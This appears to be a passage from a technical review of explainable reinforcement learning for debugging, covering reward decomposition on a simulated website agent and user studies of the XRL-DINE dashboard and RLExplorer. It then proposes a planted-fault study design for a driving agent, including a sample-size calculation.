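Changing nothing beats adding a server by 0.4 in both the original and the relative values. The subtraction removes the same amount from every action, so it doesn't affect an RDX. Changing nothing scores 0.5 higher on user satisfaction and 0.5 higher on running costs, but 0.6 lower on revenue. User satisfaction alone wouldn't outweigh revenue, so the agent's choice also depends on running costs. A developer who thinks revenue should outweigh both can see that the choice would reverse if the weight on revenue rose by more than two thirds.

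Feit and colleagues tried the tool on SWIM, a simulated website. The agent could add or remove servers and change how many requests received optional content such as recommendations. When traffic rose, it switched this content off and ran two fewer servers than before, giving up revenue to keep users satisfied and costs low. The dashboard showed that the revenue type had favored more servers for most of this period. Whether this tradeoff is a fault depends on what the website's owners want, which a developer can ask them.

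The example also shows why reward types need careful definition. To prevent constant changes, the researchers gave the agent a small penalty for every action except doing nothing, and they added this penalty to all three reward types. If doing nothing has a higher bar for user satisfaction, the difference may therefore be partly due to the absence of the penalty. A separate reward type for this penalty would be clearer.

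Unlike Septon and colleagues, Feit and colleagues used the drQ update, so the component values estimate what the whole agent will earn. The tool is also limited by its need for Q-values, so it does not work with agents that only adjust a policy. Delayed effects can be confusing, because a new server takes time to start while switching off optional content helps at once. Developers also have to decide how many moments to mark. Over 62,000 steps, the share marked for disagreement ranged from almost none to all, depending on the threshold.

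### Testing the dashboard with software engineers

In *A User Study on Explainable Online Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Systems*, Metzger, Laufer and colleagues (2023) gave the dashboard to 54 software engineers, 82% of whom were students or researchers. The engineers answered eight multiple-choice questions about 21 steps of the SWIM example. The questions covered why the website was in a certain state, why the agent had preferred one action to another, and which goal the agent was pursuing.

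On average, participants answered 76% of the questions correctly, compared with 21% for random answers, and took a little over a minute per question. They found it hardest to explain why the agent had made one decision instead of another. Participants correctly answered the two slowest questions of this kind 61% and 63% of the time, compared with 94% for the easiest question in the study. This difficulty matters for reward decomposition because its main purpose is to compare two actions.

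Random guessing is a weak standard for engineers who can see a record of the states, actions and rewards. They might work out some of the answers from that record, particularly those about how the website reached its current state. Metzger and colleagues decided against a control group because they thought people without XRL-DINE would have no realistic chance of answering correctly, but a control group could have tested that assumption.

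The researchers excluded another 23 people who started the questionnaire but didn't finish it. If the dashboard confused some of these people, the 76% is too high. Of the 54 who finished, only 22 answered all the control questions about the instructions correctly. Those 22 did better than average, with 82% correct. Participants generally thought the dashboard was useful, but 31% disagreed that it was easy to learn.

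Metzger, Laufer and colleagues (2024) added a control group in the journal version of the study. They divided 73 software engineers into a group with the dashboard and a group without it, and measured confidence as well as correct answers. This design can separate the dashboard's effect from what engineers could work out without it. But the participants still answered questions about an agent's decisions and did not have to find or repair a fault.

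### Measuring debugging directly

*Toward Debugging Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs with RLExplorer* (Bouchoucha, Haj Yahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that came closer to a debugging task. RLExplorer monitors training and warns the developer about suspicious patterns. For example, it reports when an agent repeats the same action many times in an episode and suggests that the agent may need more exploration. RLExplorer does not explain individual decisions, but the experiment could serve as a model for testing tools that do.

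A test of RLExplorer added five faults to a short program that trains a deep Q-network to balance a pole on a cart. In one fault, the program never updated the older copy of the network that calculates the training targets. In another, exploration ended too quickly. Fifteen people with experience of reinforcement learning searched for faults by hand for 15 minutes and then with RLExplorer for another 10. They found an average of 0.87 faults by hand and 3.13 more with the tool. Six people found nothing by hand, but everyone found at least one fault with RLExplorer. The average time per fault fell from about seven minutes to under four.

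The design favoured the tool in several ways. Everyone worked by hand first, so they already knew the program before using RLExplorer. The researchers allowed less time with the tool to compensate, but we can't tell from this how much the practice helped. They also marked where the faults were in the code, which removed much of the work of finding them, and the tool already had checks for similar problems. The difference is large enough to suggest a real benefit for faults of these kinds, but users are unlikely to find 3.6 times as many faults on an ordinary project.

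The participants only had to identify the causes, not correct them. A programmer might find that exploration ends too quickly and then make it last so long that the agent never settles on a good policy. A complete test of debugging would therefore include retraining the agent after the repair and checking whether the repair worked.

### Choosing objective measures

Gyevnar and Towers describe objective ways to evaluate explanations of reinforcement learning, including whether people can use an explanation to answer a question or act on it. An objective measure has an answer that doesn't depend on the participant's opinion, such as the goal a researcher gave the agent. For debugging, the most direct measure is whether the programmer repairs the fault.

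Gajcin and colleagues scored counterfactuals for their bike-sharing agent by how often each method found one, how long it took, how similar the states were and whether they were possible. A computer can calculate these objective measures without involving a user. They are useful for rejecting a slow or unrealistic method, but a method could score well on all of them and still not help anyone find a fault. Similarly, a participant can correctly identify an agent's favourite reward type without knowing whether that preference is a mistake.

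Opinions are still worth collecting because, if programmers are very confident in wrong diagnoses, an explanation may lead them to stop testing too early. A study can detect this by recording their confidence before they learn whether a repair worked.

### A study with planted faults

A researcher could compare explanations for programmers by planting known faults in several copies of an agent. The faults should come from real projects where possible, and they should not all suit the same explanation. For a driving agent, the cases might be:

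| Planted fault | What the programmer would see | What is most likely to reveal the cause |
|---|---|---|
| The crash penalty is a tenth of the intended size | The car follows other cars too closely | Component values |
| Shadows appeared only next to obstacles in training | The car brakes for shadows on a clear road | A saliency map or a counterfactual state |
| The speed of the car ahead is missing from the inputs | The car brakes too late | Component values compared with rewards received |
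| The program never updates the older copy of the network | The car drives badly in many situations | Training logs |
| None | The car takes an unusual but sensible route | Any evidence that the route is sensible |

Including a case without a fault would show whether an explanation leads people to repair something that already works. Researchers could also check whether the charts distract people from ordinary debugging by adding a fault in the training program.

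Every programmer would have the source code, the training logs, recorded drives and a simulator. Each would also get one of component values with RDXs, saliency maps, counterfactual states or no explanation. All versions should use drQ, even when the programmer doesn't see the component values, so that everyone assigned the same fault examines the same agent. Before starting, the programmers would practise with each tool on a different agent and answer a few questions to show that they can read it.

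Each programmer could work on four cases, one with each of the three kinds of explanation and one with no explanation. The researcher would vary the order of the cases and which fault goes with which explanation, so that no method always comes last or gets the easiest fault. Nobody should mark where the fault is.

The study would have three main scores:

- **Faults found.** The programmer has to name the cause, such as a crash penalty that is too small, and not just the symptom. The person who grades the answers should not know which explanation the programmer used.
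- **Correct repairs.** The researcher retrains the repaired agent several times and tests it in new situations, using measures such as crashes per hour that don't change with the reward. A repair fails if it removes the original problem but creates another.
- **Time.** The clock runs until the programmer submits a repair, up to a fixed limit.

Average solving time can be misleading when some people don't finish. Suppose programmers with one tool solve an easy case in 5 minutes but never solve a hard one, while those with another tool solve the easy case in 5 minutes and the hard one in 25. If the researcher averages only the solved cases, the better tool appears to take three times as long, 15 minutes instead of 5. The researcher should instead report how many cases programmers had solved after 10, 20 and 30 minutes.

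Retraining a driving agent may take hours. To keep sessions short, the researcher could train agents with the most likely repairs in advance and show the results immediately. For unusual repairs, the researcher could train the agent overnight and pause the timer until the programmer returns.

The study would need many more attempts than Bouchoucha and colleagues' 15 participants could provide. Suppose that programmers correctly repair 40% of the cases without an explanation and 60% with one. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, a simple calculation gives

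n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 − 0.4)² ≈ 94

attempts with each kind of explanation and another 94 without one. If each programmer attempts one case of each kind, that means about 94 programmers. Comparing the same person's results across cases may reduce this number somewhat, while testing several explanations against one another would increase it. With only 24 attempts of each kind, the study could reliably detect only a difference of roughly 40 percentage points. A smaller study could begin with reward decomposition and a control condition, and add the other methods if the first results are promising.

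Septon and colleagues' study leaves open whether inaccurate reward bars are worse than none, which one more condition could test. The researcher could keep the same driving agent but calculate a second set of component values by the HRA rule, for display only. Some programmers would see these values and others the drQ values. The inaccurate bars are worse than none if programmers who see the HRA values make more wrong repairs than those who get no explanation.
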